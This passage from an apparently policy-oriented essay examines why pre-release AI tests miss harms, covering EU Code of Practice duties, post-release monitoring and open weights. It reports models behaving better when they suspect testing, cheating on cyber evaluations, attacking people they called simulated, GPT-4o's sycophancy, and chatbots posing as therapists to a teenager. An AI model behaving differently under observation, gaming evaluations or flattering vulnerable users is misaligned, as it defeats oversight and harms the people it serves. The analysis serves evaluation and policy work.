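Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but may have reached it for different reasons. If GPT-5.5 held back mainly because the attack looked difficult, it might attack in a setting where the attack was easier. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest this could partly explain why more capable successors attacked more often. Testers can't tell from a count of bad outcomes whether a model showed restraint or lacked the opportunity, so they have to examine how it reached its decision.

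Mythos 5 was also well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in the original incident, so the more dangerous of the two models was the same in the simulation and in real use. This match is weaker evidence that the simulation can predict harm than it looks, because the researchers designed the simulation after the incident and modelled it on what had happened.

### Why test awareness weakens the evidence

Tests before release can fail to predict harm in use if a product behaves differently when tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only then, so regulators' measurements were accurate for the test but not for normal driving. AI models can now often recognise tests too, even without being programmed to do so.

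UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases. In the technical paper behind the report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues find that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

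A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without behaving differently. But if it does behave better when it suspects a test, most of the runs are evidence only of how it behaves under that suspicion. Suppose testers run 1,000 trials and see no harmful behaviour. If every trial counts, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. If the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only 40 trials show how it behaves without that suspicion, and testers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7%. The 7% figure also assumes that the 40 trials are typical and that the model's written reasoning reveals every suspicion.

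There is evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it reduced that behaviour. Hobbhahn's employer, Apollo Research (2026), warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless under evaluation and act differently after release, and that more capable models will probably hide this better.

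Anthropic examines its models' internal activity as well as their output. In 43% of transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, investigators connected internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic does not estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This seems fair, because readers need the size of the effect to know how much to discount the results.

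The same doubt applies to the newest models in the table. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in only 2% of its runs, while the later Anthropic models did so far more often. The researchers therefore can't tell whether the later models attacked less because their training was better or because they recognised the test. In a separate investigation of its own incidents, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased across its models over time, which is some evidence for better training.

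A model can also behave worse in a test than it would elsewhere if it concludes that no real person will be harmed. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% figure may overstate the danger. This only partly discounts the figure, because during the July incident Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model has stated that the setting is fake.

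### Better tests and their costs

Defenders of testing before release can accept most of this and answer that the tests should improve. Testers could, for example, give models more computation and better tools, so that results come closer to what a determined user could achieve. Such tests cost more, and their results need careful checking. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber ability, and a score obtained by cheating may overstate a model's skill at the task.

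Safety margins help when the direction and rough size of the error are known, but they are harder to set for behaviour. In the Oxford trial, a margin on the rate of wrong answers would have had to be thirteenfold, and nobody could have known that before running the trial.

Testers can also make the setting more realistic, as the Code's rule on matching the expected context of use requires. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage research in a simulated AI laboratory, and confirmed no cases. But hiding a test from a capable agent is difficult. When AISI ran an open-source agent inside a sealed-off part of its research platform, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed some of the institute's recent research activity.

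Realistic tests can also be dangerous. The open internet access that made the July test realistic also put real people at risk. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations afterwards. It resumed most of its work around the beginning of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Those limits make the tests safer, but an agent may also take them as a sign that it is being tested.

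Trials with real users most directly address the gap between models and people. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), patients with upcoming appointments used an agent in the Google Health App. All three groups had the same screens and only the agent's instructions differed, so a difference between the groups could be traced to those instructions. The makers of the language app could run a similar trial with two sets of instructions and a few hundred learners.

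Such trials are slow. The Oxford trial was published in *Nature Medicine* nearly two years after the models it tested were released, and by then developers had replaced them several times. Trials also can't ethically expose people to the most serious dangers, and a few hundred volunteers will rarely include anyone in a crisis. An easier step is to test a model on messages that resemble what patients write. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* does this by checking whether a model asks the key questions first and corrects unsafe plans, with and without a short added instruction.

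### What the developer of the chat model can infer

The developer in the invented example tested its model on fluent and hesitant writers with thoughts of suicide and predicted about 53 dangerous replies a year.

The model gave 24 dangerous replies to hesitant writers, so the finding that it responds badly to some of them holds whatever is later learned about the setting. A good app might still prevent such replies from reaching anyone. The comparison between the two groups is also fairly reliable, because the difference is large and the testers treated both groups the same way.

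The low rate for fluent writers deserves less trust, because the true rate could be higher if the model detected that the conversations were a test and responded more cautiously. The developer could check the model's reasoning for signs that it detected the test, and repeat the test with messages that real users have agreed to share.

The figure of 53 is the least reliable, even if every reply in the test was typical, because it depends on how many learners confide in an app, how clearly they do so, and what its makers have told the model to do. Every simulated user disclosed the problem, but a real learner might hint at it once during an exercise and then return to the exercise. The developer will need records from actual use to find out whether the yearly number is nearer 5 or 500.

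## Which harms do capability thresholds miss?

The developer in the invented case had tested how its model answers people with thoughts of suicide, so it had a figure, even if that figure was open to doubt. If it had tested only for the abilities in a typical frontier safety policy, it would have had no figure. Comforting someone, editing a photograph and sorting CVs are not dangerous abilities. Most recent chatbots can do at least two of the three, and customers want them to do it well.

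Capability thresholds work for harms that require a rare ability, but they can miss harms that require only a common one. The expected harm then depends on how many people use the model, who they are and what they rely on it for. A tiny chance of harm per conversation matters if there are hundreds of millions of conversations, and a reply that wouldn't hurt most adults can endanger a 14-year-old in despair.

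Some harms that capability thresholds miss come from too little ability. A model that is bad at recognising despair is more dangerous as a confidant than one that is good at it. A policy that adds safeguards only as a model becomes more capable does not protect against this kind of failure.

### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

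OpenAI had run standard tests of maths, coding and chat on the update, and experienced staff had spent time talking to the model. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also checked replies to questions about suicide and health. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. Its staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but nobody had turned that work into a release test. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against good test scores and happy users, and released the update.

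A trial that measures what users like is a poor way to detect sycophancy, because people often enjoy being agreed with. The same weakness probably affected the training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI noticed the problem by monitoring early use and reading feedback over a weekend. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and decided that behavioural problems could block a release even when the measurements looked good.

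OpenAI also learned that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, a use that had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Because OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself, it can study how people use it. A developer that sells its model to app makers would have been less likely to notice the change.

Even a brief mistake was serious because ChatGPT had so many users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number at 500 million a week. If one in 100,000 of them had acted on bad advice during those few days, that would have been 5,000 people.

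### From percentages to people

Six months later, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the shares of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of a crisis. The Decoder converted these shares into numbers of people, based on about 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
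|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so adding up the last column would overcount them. The total is between 1.2 million and just under 3 million people.

OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the results a lot. Suppose 1,500 of every million users are in crisis, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 users correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so counting the flags would overstate the number of users in crisis by more than half.

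The figures also count people who show signs of a crisis, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have received good advice. But the estimates show that a context can make up a small share of use and still involve more people than live in a large city. OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts in about 0.05% of messages, so a reviewer who read 1,000 random messages would have only a 39% chance of seeing any such message.

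By the time it published the estimates, OpenAI had retrained the model with help from more than 170 clinicians. It estimated that the retrained model gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standards. On a set of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the earlier version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 50% of cases, and the new version in 97%. OpenAI chose those conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. The clinicians agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases, so the right answer was not always obvious.

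OpenAI then added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for its future models. It did so voluntarily, more than two years after large numbers of people had started to confide in chatbots.

### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Character.AI users can talk to chatbots that play celebrities or fictional characters, and can create their own characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide.

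In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee that a chatbot had presented itself to her son as a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist. She said the platform had no means of protecting him or alerting an adult when he confided suicidal thoughts. Other families brought similar cases. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that the two companies agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several of the cases and that the court filings contain no admission of liability.

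Because the companies settled, no trial established what caused the deaths or what Character.AI had assessed before launch. Accounts of what happened come mainly from the families. Garcia quotes Noam Shazeer, one of the founders, as saying that the company wanted to release the technology quickly and "let people use it however they want", which describes launching a product without specifying a context of use. She also says that the company marketed the app as safe for children aged 12 and over. If so, it knew that its users would probably include children.

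Parents and their lawyers brought these harms to public attention. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) calls the case a novel one on what counts as a design defect in a consumer AI product. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character.AI, becoming the first US state to bring a case over harm from a chatbot. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) also reports that 42 attorneys general had written to more than a dozen technology companies a month earlier, urging them to guard against sycophantic and delusional replies.

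Character.AI added pop-ups that direct people to mental-health resources, introduced age checks, and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Lawyers for the families worried about the last change because young people who depended on a character would suddenly lose it. If a developer waits to act until people rely on its product, the remedy may also put them at risk.

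Character.ai filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its chief executive blamed legal and regulatory difficulties, among others, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports five settled cases.

The families allege that chatbots harmed children through fluent, affectionate conversation, in roles such as lover and therapist that no chatbot should have played for them. None of their claims depends on an ability that a frontier safety policy covers. Later developers will find it hard to claim that they couldn't foresee children using chatbots this way. Nolan cites a July 2025 study by the non-profit Common Sense Media, which found that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion.

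### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around the start of January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real people without their consent. On 9 January, Nolan reported that Musk had restricted Grok's image tools after a wave of such images of women and children.

xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 concentrated on malicious uses such as weapons and cyberattacks, and on loss of control. A model could therefore satisfy every threshold in it and still edit a photograph of a stranger to make them appear undressed. This takes only ordinary image editing, of the kind a clothes shop might use to show customers how they would look in a coat.

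People who tried to list misuses in advance had done better. NIST's draft guidance on misuse covered intimate images of real people in January 2025, and the EU's Code of Practice named them as an example of a risk in July. A request doesn't show whether the person in the picture has consented, but a developer can deal with that uncertainty by having the model refuse to sexualise any identifiable person, which would rule out few legitimate uses.

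Grok added little to what a determined abuser could already do with "nudification" apps, but it greatly increased the number of people who could do it with little effort. People have to look for those apps, whereas Grok answers posts on X, a large social network, where anyone could ask for an image and many others could see the result. A developer that considered only marginal risk might have dismissed the problem because the apps already existed.

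The public setting also exposed the harm quickly. If people had made the same images in a private app, many of the victims might never have known.

The EU responded by adding a ninth banned practice to the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the ban covers AI systems that generate sexually explicit or intimate content without consent, or child sexual abuse material. It has applied since 2 December 2026, as 高 reported it would, nearly eleven months after Musk restricted the tools. The other eight bans took effect in February 2025, so lawmakers had already listed unacceptable uses and left this one out.

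A ban has an advantage over a capability threshold because regulators do not have to show that a model is unusually powerful or that the risk is systemic. But a ban deals with one harm, after that harm has become notorious.

### Ranking job applicants

Unfair ranking is harder to notice than either of the other harms, because a rejected applicant has no conversation to show a lawyer or image to report. Most of the evidence comes from audits in which researchers give a model CVs that differ only in details suggesting the applicant's race or gender.

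Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested for hiring bias in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and in several open-weight models. Earlier studies had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate was enough to remove bias. Karvonen and Marks made the hiring task more realistic by adding a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Bias then appeared even when models were told not to discriminate, with differences of up to 12% in interview rates.

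Where the models were biased, they favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Many people would have expected the opposite, which is a good reason to measure the direction of bias instead of assuming it. The models are now more than a year old, so the size of the effect may have changed. The more durable finding is that a test can miss a model's bias if it leaves out the details of a real vacancy.

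Karvonen and Marks greatly reduced the bias by finding and neutralising the patterns inside a model that represent race and gender. The recruitment agency in the invented case could not do this because it reaches its model through a programming interface and can't alter the model's internal workings. It could audit the model and complain about the result, but only the developer could apply this remedy.

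An agency that didn't run an audit would be unlikely to notice a problem in its own records. Suppose a model shortlists 30% of applicants from one group and 27% of equally qualified applicants from another. The agency would need about 3,500 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap with the usual statistical test, but the recruiter had 200 CVs in total. If every agency used the model and a million people from the second group applied for jobs, 30,000 of them would miss a place on a shortlist because of the gap.

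Job applicants can also find it hard to tell whether an AI system unfairly disadvantaged them because, as the European Commission notes, it is often impossible to find out why a system made a decision. The EU AI Act's rules for recruitment tools should help, but they do not apply until December 2027.

### How the Code treats these harms

The Code of Practice lists all three harms as examples of risks to consider. But signatories may then drop any risk that is not specific to the most advanced models, except the four compulsory ones, which include cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

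Samwald and colleagues define harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. This definition may not cover emotional reliance, such as when an app keeps a lonely teenager talking. Unfair ranking does not resemble any of the four risks.

The Code also lists characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk, such as growing with a model's reach, developing quickly and being hard to reverse. The Grok images had all of these. On a natural reading, though, these characteristics can only support a finding of systemic risk, and a risk must still be specific to advanced capabilities to qualify. Signatories must therefore ask whether a new model made the harm possible, although for a harm of this kind it would be more useful to ask how many people the model will expose to it.

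If a signatory keeps one of these risks, it has to decide how much of that risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, it would normally define tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. Such tiers make little sense for emotional reliance, since nobody can name the level of friendliness at which a chatbot becomes dangerous. Samwald and colleagues therefore allow other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four compulsory risks.

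A signatory could, for example, limit the rate of dangerous replies, but whether a model passed could depend on how the limit was applied. The developer in the invented case found dangerous replies to 0.5% of disclosures from fluent writers and 6% of those from hesitant writers, whose disclosures made up a tenth of the total. The average is about 1%, so the model would meet a 2% limit on all disclosures combined. If the same limit applied to each group separately, the model would fail for hesitant writers, at three times the limit.

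Measure 4.1 gives developers a workable way to handle harms that capability thresholds miss, but it applies only to risks that the signatory has chosen to keep.

### Which risks should developers have to assess?

The lead drafters of the Code's safety chapter defend a narrow scope. In a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they urge the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. They wrote the chapter for 5 to 15 providers, and they warn that hundreds of models may soon exceed the Act's computing threshold. They thought the AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 people. A unit that small might not check anything well if it had to cover every developer and every kind of harm.

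Another good argument for focusing on the most extreme risks is that developers have to get them right before release, because the harm can't be undone. Nobody can recall a pathogen once it has spread, whereas OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days. Developers can learn about many other risks from use, and OpenAI expects its own tests to lag behind real use in revealing subtle problems such as a change of tone. Employment law, consumer law and product liability already deal with most ordinary harms, and the authorities that enforce them know their fields better than an AI developer does.

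Critics of a narrow scope can answer that "reversible" here means reversible for society. A death is final for a family, and a victim cannot recall an image thousands of people have copied. Other laws have also been slow in all three cases. Garcia waited more than a year for a settlement, the EU's ban on intimate images took most of a year, and its rules for recruitment tools are still a year away. Lawsuits also require people to know they have been harmed, and rejected applicants rarely know.

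Estimates of expected harm are too uncertain to rank a rare mass-casualty attack against more frequent individual deaths. Suppose a model creates a one in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people, which is ten expected deaths a year. Suppose also that bad replies contribute each year to the deaths of one in 100,000 of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal intent, which is twelve deaths a year. Nobody knows either probability to within a factor of ten, and a small change in either would reverse the order.

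The two kinds of risk differ more in what a developer can do about them. A developer can measure within days how often its model gives a dangerous reply, sexualises a photograph or ranks identical CVs differently. There are also plenty of ideas about what to test. Ziosi and colleagues count biased outputs among the risks of the most advanced models and note a growing number of published lists of harms, including lists for chatbots, mental health and deepfakes.

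This favours keeping capability thresholds for catastrophic harms and adding a short set of compulsory tests for common ones, each with a maximum failure rate. The tests would take little attention away from weapons and cyberattacks, and the AI Office could compare results across developers. They should also apply to models below the computing threshold for systemic risk, whose providers currently have no duty under the Act to assess how people might be harmed.

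A compulsory list of harms would still contain only those that somebody had thought to measure. If regulators had written one in early 2025, they would probably have included replies about suicide, which OpenAI was already testing, and left out sycophancy, which OpenAI was not testing.

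## Who can see and correct uses after release?

OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update within days because it runs ChatGPT itself, so it could see how people were using the model and change it for everyone at once. When nobody can list a model's uses in advance, safety depends on someone noticing a harmful use and someone being able to stop it. These may be different companies, and once anyone can download a model, there may be no one who can do either for every copy.

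### Four ways to reach a model

What a developer can see depends mainly on whose computers run the model and who built the product around it.

| How people reach the model | What the developer sees | What the developer can change | What others see and can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app | Conversations, feedback and account history | The model, its instructions, filters and accounts | Users see what happens next, and can report it or leave |
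| A programming interface | Requests and replies, but not the finished product or its effects | The model, filters and a customer's access | The app maker sees its users, and can rewrite instructions, add human checks or switch models |
| A third-party host | Whatever the host agrees to share | Future versions and the terms of the licence | The host can keep records, add filters and cut off customers |
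| Open weights on a user's own computers | Downloads, public discussion and published research | Future releases only | Whoever runs the copy sees everything and can remove the safeguards |

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) illustrates how much less a developer can see when people use its model through a programming interface rather than its own app. In Claude Code, its own programming tool, Anthropic can follow a piece of work from start to finish and see when people interrupt. On its interface for other companies, it sees separate requests and cannot reliably tell which ones belong to the same task. It therefore studied individual "tool calls", in which a model acts through other software, for example by running code or sending a message.

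Anthropic estimated that 73% of a random sample of 998,481 tool calls had a person involved in some way and that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The recruitment agency's automatic rejections would also be irreversible. Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper limit because its classifier sometimes detected a person where there was none. But it also warns that people may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see them. It couldn't tell whether the financial trades its model ordered took place.

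When a third party hosts a model, that company's settings can also affect how the model behaves. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) compared nine developers and seven hosts using public documents and ordinary access. Microsoft's Azure service applies default content filters that OpenAI's own interface does not, so customers of the two get different behaviour from the same model. A developer that stops offering a model also can't assume that hosts have stopped. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own interface on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. These were routine retirements, and a contract may allow faster action in an emergency.

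### How developers learn what people do

Developers have far too many user conversations to read, and many are private. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for Anthropic to analyze conversations with its own models. A model answers set questions about each conversation in a sample, such as what task the user is working on. Software groups similar answers, a model writes a short description of each group, and the system drops any group that contains too few people or conversations. Researchers see only the descriptions and counts for the remaining groups.

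Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used this tool in *Who's in Charge?* to estimate how often a conversation might distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Anthropic's consumer app. A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated each of the three risks as none, mild, moderate or severe, and flagged warning signs such as a user in crisis.

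About 1,100 of the 1.5 million conversations, or 0.076%, showed potential for severely distorted beliefs. In some of these, the model had told people that they were right that they were being followed, or that they were prophets. At 100 million conversations a day, the same rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. Roughly one in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability. Among conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those about software.

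In tests against human ratings, the small model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and the larger one came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, though that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The researchers could study only single conversations, which is a bigger limitation. Some users came back to say they regretted sending a message the model had written, but if a person acts on bad advice and never mentions it, the conversation doesn't show it. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their counts of actual harm are probably too low.

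Usage studies can also correct a developer's guess about how common each use is, which is the n in the sum over contexts. Economists at OpenAI and Harvard studied ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. The HBS AI Institute puts the sample at about 1.1 million conversations, while OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts it at 1.5 million. Software removed identifying details and sorted the messages, and no researcher saw them. Everyday requests for information and practical guidance were common, and coding was not the main use. But on Anthropic's programming interface, software engineering made up nearly half of all tool calls, so a survey of one product's uses is a poor guide to another's.

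### What the surveys leave out

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies of its usage data, each covering about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that one group, at Stanford, found people delegating consequential work in over half of the conversations, more than earlier research had suggested. Letting outsiders choose the questions helps because a developer is unlikely to ask about a use it has never considered.

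According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the studies included no data from business customers or the programming interface, so they would have missed both the recruiter and the language app. Anthropic also found that the tool is sensitive to how questions are worded. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", the model will report a fault in every one. Such mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

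Dropping small groups protects privacy but also hides rare uses. In the earlier invented example, 10,000 of ten million sessions were for unlisted uses, and those sessions caused most of the expected harm. Suppose they were split evenly among 100 uses, with 100 sessions each. A sample of 250,000 sessions would contain two or three from each use. If the tool dropped every group with fewer than 50 conversations, none of the 100 uses would appear as its own group.

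Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group size substantially. It had asked specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the published results. In two weeks they identified no one, but they did link one group to a well-known piece of software. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) argues that this audit does not rule out a different attack, in which someone plants large numbers of fake conversations so that a target's details show up in a summary. Anthropic considers this attack impractical, partly because the company reveals a study's dates only afterwards. *CLIOPATRA* replies that outside researchers or their acquaintances may now have the means and the motive. Larger groups are a reasonable precaution, but they make these surveys even less likely to reveal a new use while it is still small.

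Abuse investigations can find rarer uses because they start from a suspicious account. In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had posed as a security firm and given Claude Code their work in small, harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. Only a company that could connect many requests from the same accounts could have done this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that monitoring users can also identify vulnerable people whom a system may be harming, but that adversaries can get around most monitoring methods. An investigator would have no reason to look at a recruiter who uses AI to rank CVs, because the recruiter is neither an attacker nor in distress.

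*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that user reports, outside research and press coverage all help reveal how released systems behave, whereas systems used only inside a company produce no such signals. But people report only what they recognise as harm. In Anthropic's feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs or decisions received more approval than average. People who are affected by a system but don't use it, such as rejected applicants, can't give feedback through it.

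### The Code's duties after release

Post-market monitoring means gathering information about a model's uses and effects once it is on the market. Measure 3.5 of the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to do this until the model is retired. It lists eleven methods, including feedback forms, talks with affected people, and searches of public forums and known malware. Signatories must "take into account" these methods but don't have to use any particular one. The firmest requirement is that signatories monitor the model as part of the system in their own products, and no equivalent rule covers customers' apps.

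Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. This matters because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or could discourage it.

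The other duties each have a trigger and, in most cases, a deadline.

| Trigger | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to think that the case for the model's safety no longer holds (Measure 7.6) | Update the Model Report | A reasonable time after learning of them |
| A deliberate change to the model that gives such grounds | Reassess the risks and update the report | Before releasing the change |
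| The model is among the signatory's most capable | Send the AI Office an updated report | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure (Commitment 9) | Report the incident | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Report the incident | 5 days |
| A death | Report the incident | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Report the incident | 15 days |

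A signatory sends an updated Model Report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. While an incident remains unresolved, the signatory reports again at least every four weeks, and it submits a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Some US state deadlines are shorter but apply to a narrower set of events.

The deadlines for reporting incidents start on the day the signatory learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. Suppose a learner dies in March after conversations with the language app. The family finds the conversations in June and writes to the app's makers, who mention it to the developer in September. The developer then has ten days to report, so it can meet its deadline even though the death was six months earlier.

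The language app's makers may have no duty to report a serious incident, because the AI Act places that duty on providers of high-risk systems and the app is not high-risk. The Code is meant to close this gap by requiring signatories, who are model developers, to tell downstream providers and users how to report incidents, and to look for incidents in police reports, the press and social media. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* adds that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting a serious incident, so one signatory could report a death that another would not.

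The time allowed for updating a Model Report likewise starts only when the developer learns of a change, such as the recruitment agency's automatic rejections.

### Releasing in stages, and what can't be taken back

A developer can rely less on reports that arrive after wide release by giving access to a few people first. Samwald and colleagues list this among the Code's safety measures. A signatory might start with vetted users, widen access as monitoring results come in, and withhold the model's parameters at first. The developer can also stop at each stage, provided it has decided beforehand what would make it stop.

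Early stages of a release reveal common uses better than rare harms. In the invented case, the developer expected one disclosure of suicidal thoughts in every 10,000 conversations and a dangerous reply to about 1% of them. A trial with 200,000 conversations would contain about 20 disclosures, enough to show that people confide in the model, but there is roughly a four in five chance that it would contain no dangerous reply. The early users also have to be typical of the people who will use the model later. Vetted security researchers are good at finding ways to attack a network, but a developer would learn little from them about how lonely people learning Spanish use the model.

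If monitoring shows the risk is unacceptable, a signatory must act before continuing, and may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Measure 4.2). The Commission's enforcement powers also include recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A company that runs a model on its own computers can comply by switching it off. A company that has released a model's weights can delete the download page, publish a warning and offer a safer version, but copies already downloaded will keep working.

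Safeguards for open models therefore have to withstand deliberate attempts to remove them. The strongest evidence that this is partly possible comes from removing dangerous knowledge from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added later. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. The UK's AI Security Institute had a similarly mixed result with protein models.

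A developer can also test how dangerous further training could make a model before releasing it. Before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it still performed worse than o3, one of its closed models. This is the right kind of test for open weights because it measures what the model could do after further training. But the result holds only for the training methods of the time, and a developer that later finds a better method can't recall the copies already released.

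None of this helps with harms that need only common abilities, because a developer can't filter out those abilities and still have a useful chat model. Addressing such harms depends entirely on whoever runs the copy of the model.

Open weights also have advantages after release. Outside researchers can examine the model as closely as they like, users can keep their conversations on their own computers, and a hospital that has tested one version can keep using that version.

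### How carmakers use parts built for an unknown vehicle

Car engineers already have a method for parts whose makers don't know which vehicles they will go into. In ISO 26262, the main safety standard for cars' electrical and electronic systems, such a part is called a "safety element out of context". A chip or an operating system, for example, may go into dozens of vehicles not yet designed. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ISO 26262 applies to every electrical and electronic system in a road vehicle, and that a newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, adapts it for AI models built into cars.

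The part's maker writes down what it assumes a future vehicle will require of the part. It designs and tests the part against those assumptions, then hands them over with the part. The company that builds the part into a vehicle must check each assumption against the vehicle's actual design. If one is false, the company can change the vehicle, have the part changed, or show that the difference does not affect safety.

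Suppose a chip's maker assumes that a separate timer will cut the power within 10 milliseconds if the chip stops responding. A carmaker finds that its own timer takes 50 milliseconds. That delay might be acceptable for a seat heater but not for the steering. The carmaker knows which of the two it is building, so it can judge whether the delay is acceptable without the chip's maker needing to know how the chip is used.

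This is close to what a general-purpose developer needs. Signatories of the Code already write down assumptions for the AI Office, and a developer could give its customers a similar list. The developer might state that its safety case depends on a person approving each outgoing email and on users being adults who write in a language they know well. The makers of the language app would see that the last assumption is false.

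The method works for chips because a chip has a limited number of connections, so its maker can list every assumption about the voltage, temperature and timing for each. A chat model accepts anything a person can type, and its behaviour may depend on whether a learner is fluent, hints at a problem or returns to it after an hour. Nobody knows how to list every such condition, so the developer can write only a useful but incomplete list of assumptions, and an app that satisfies all of them could still be unsafe.

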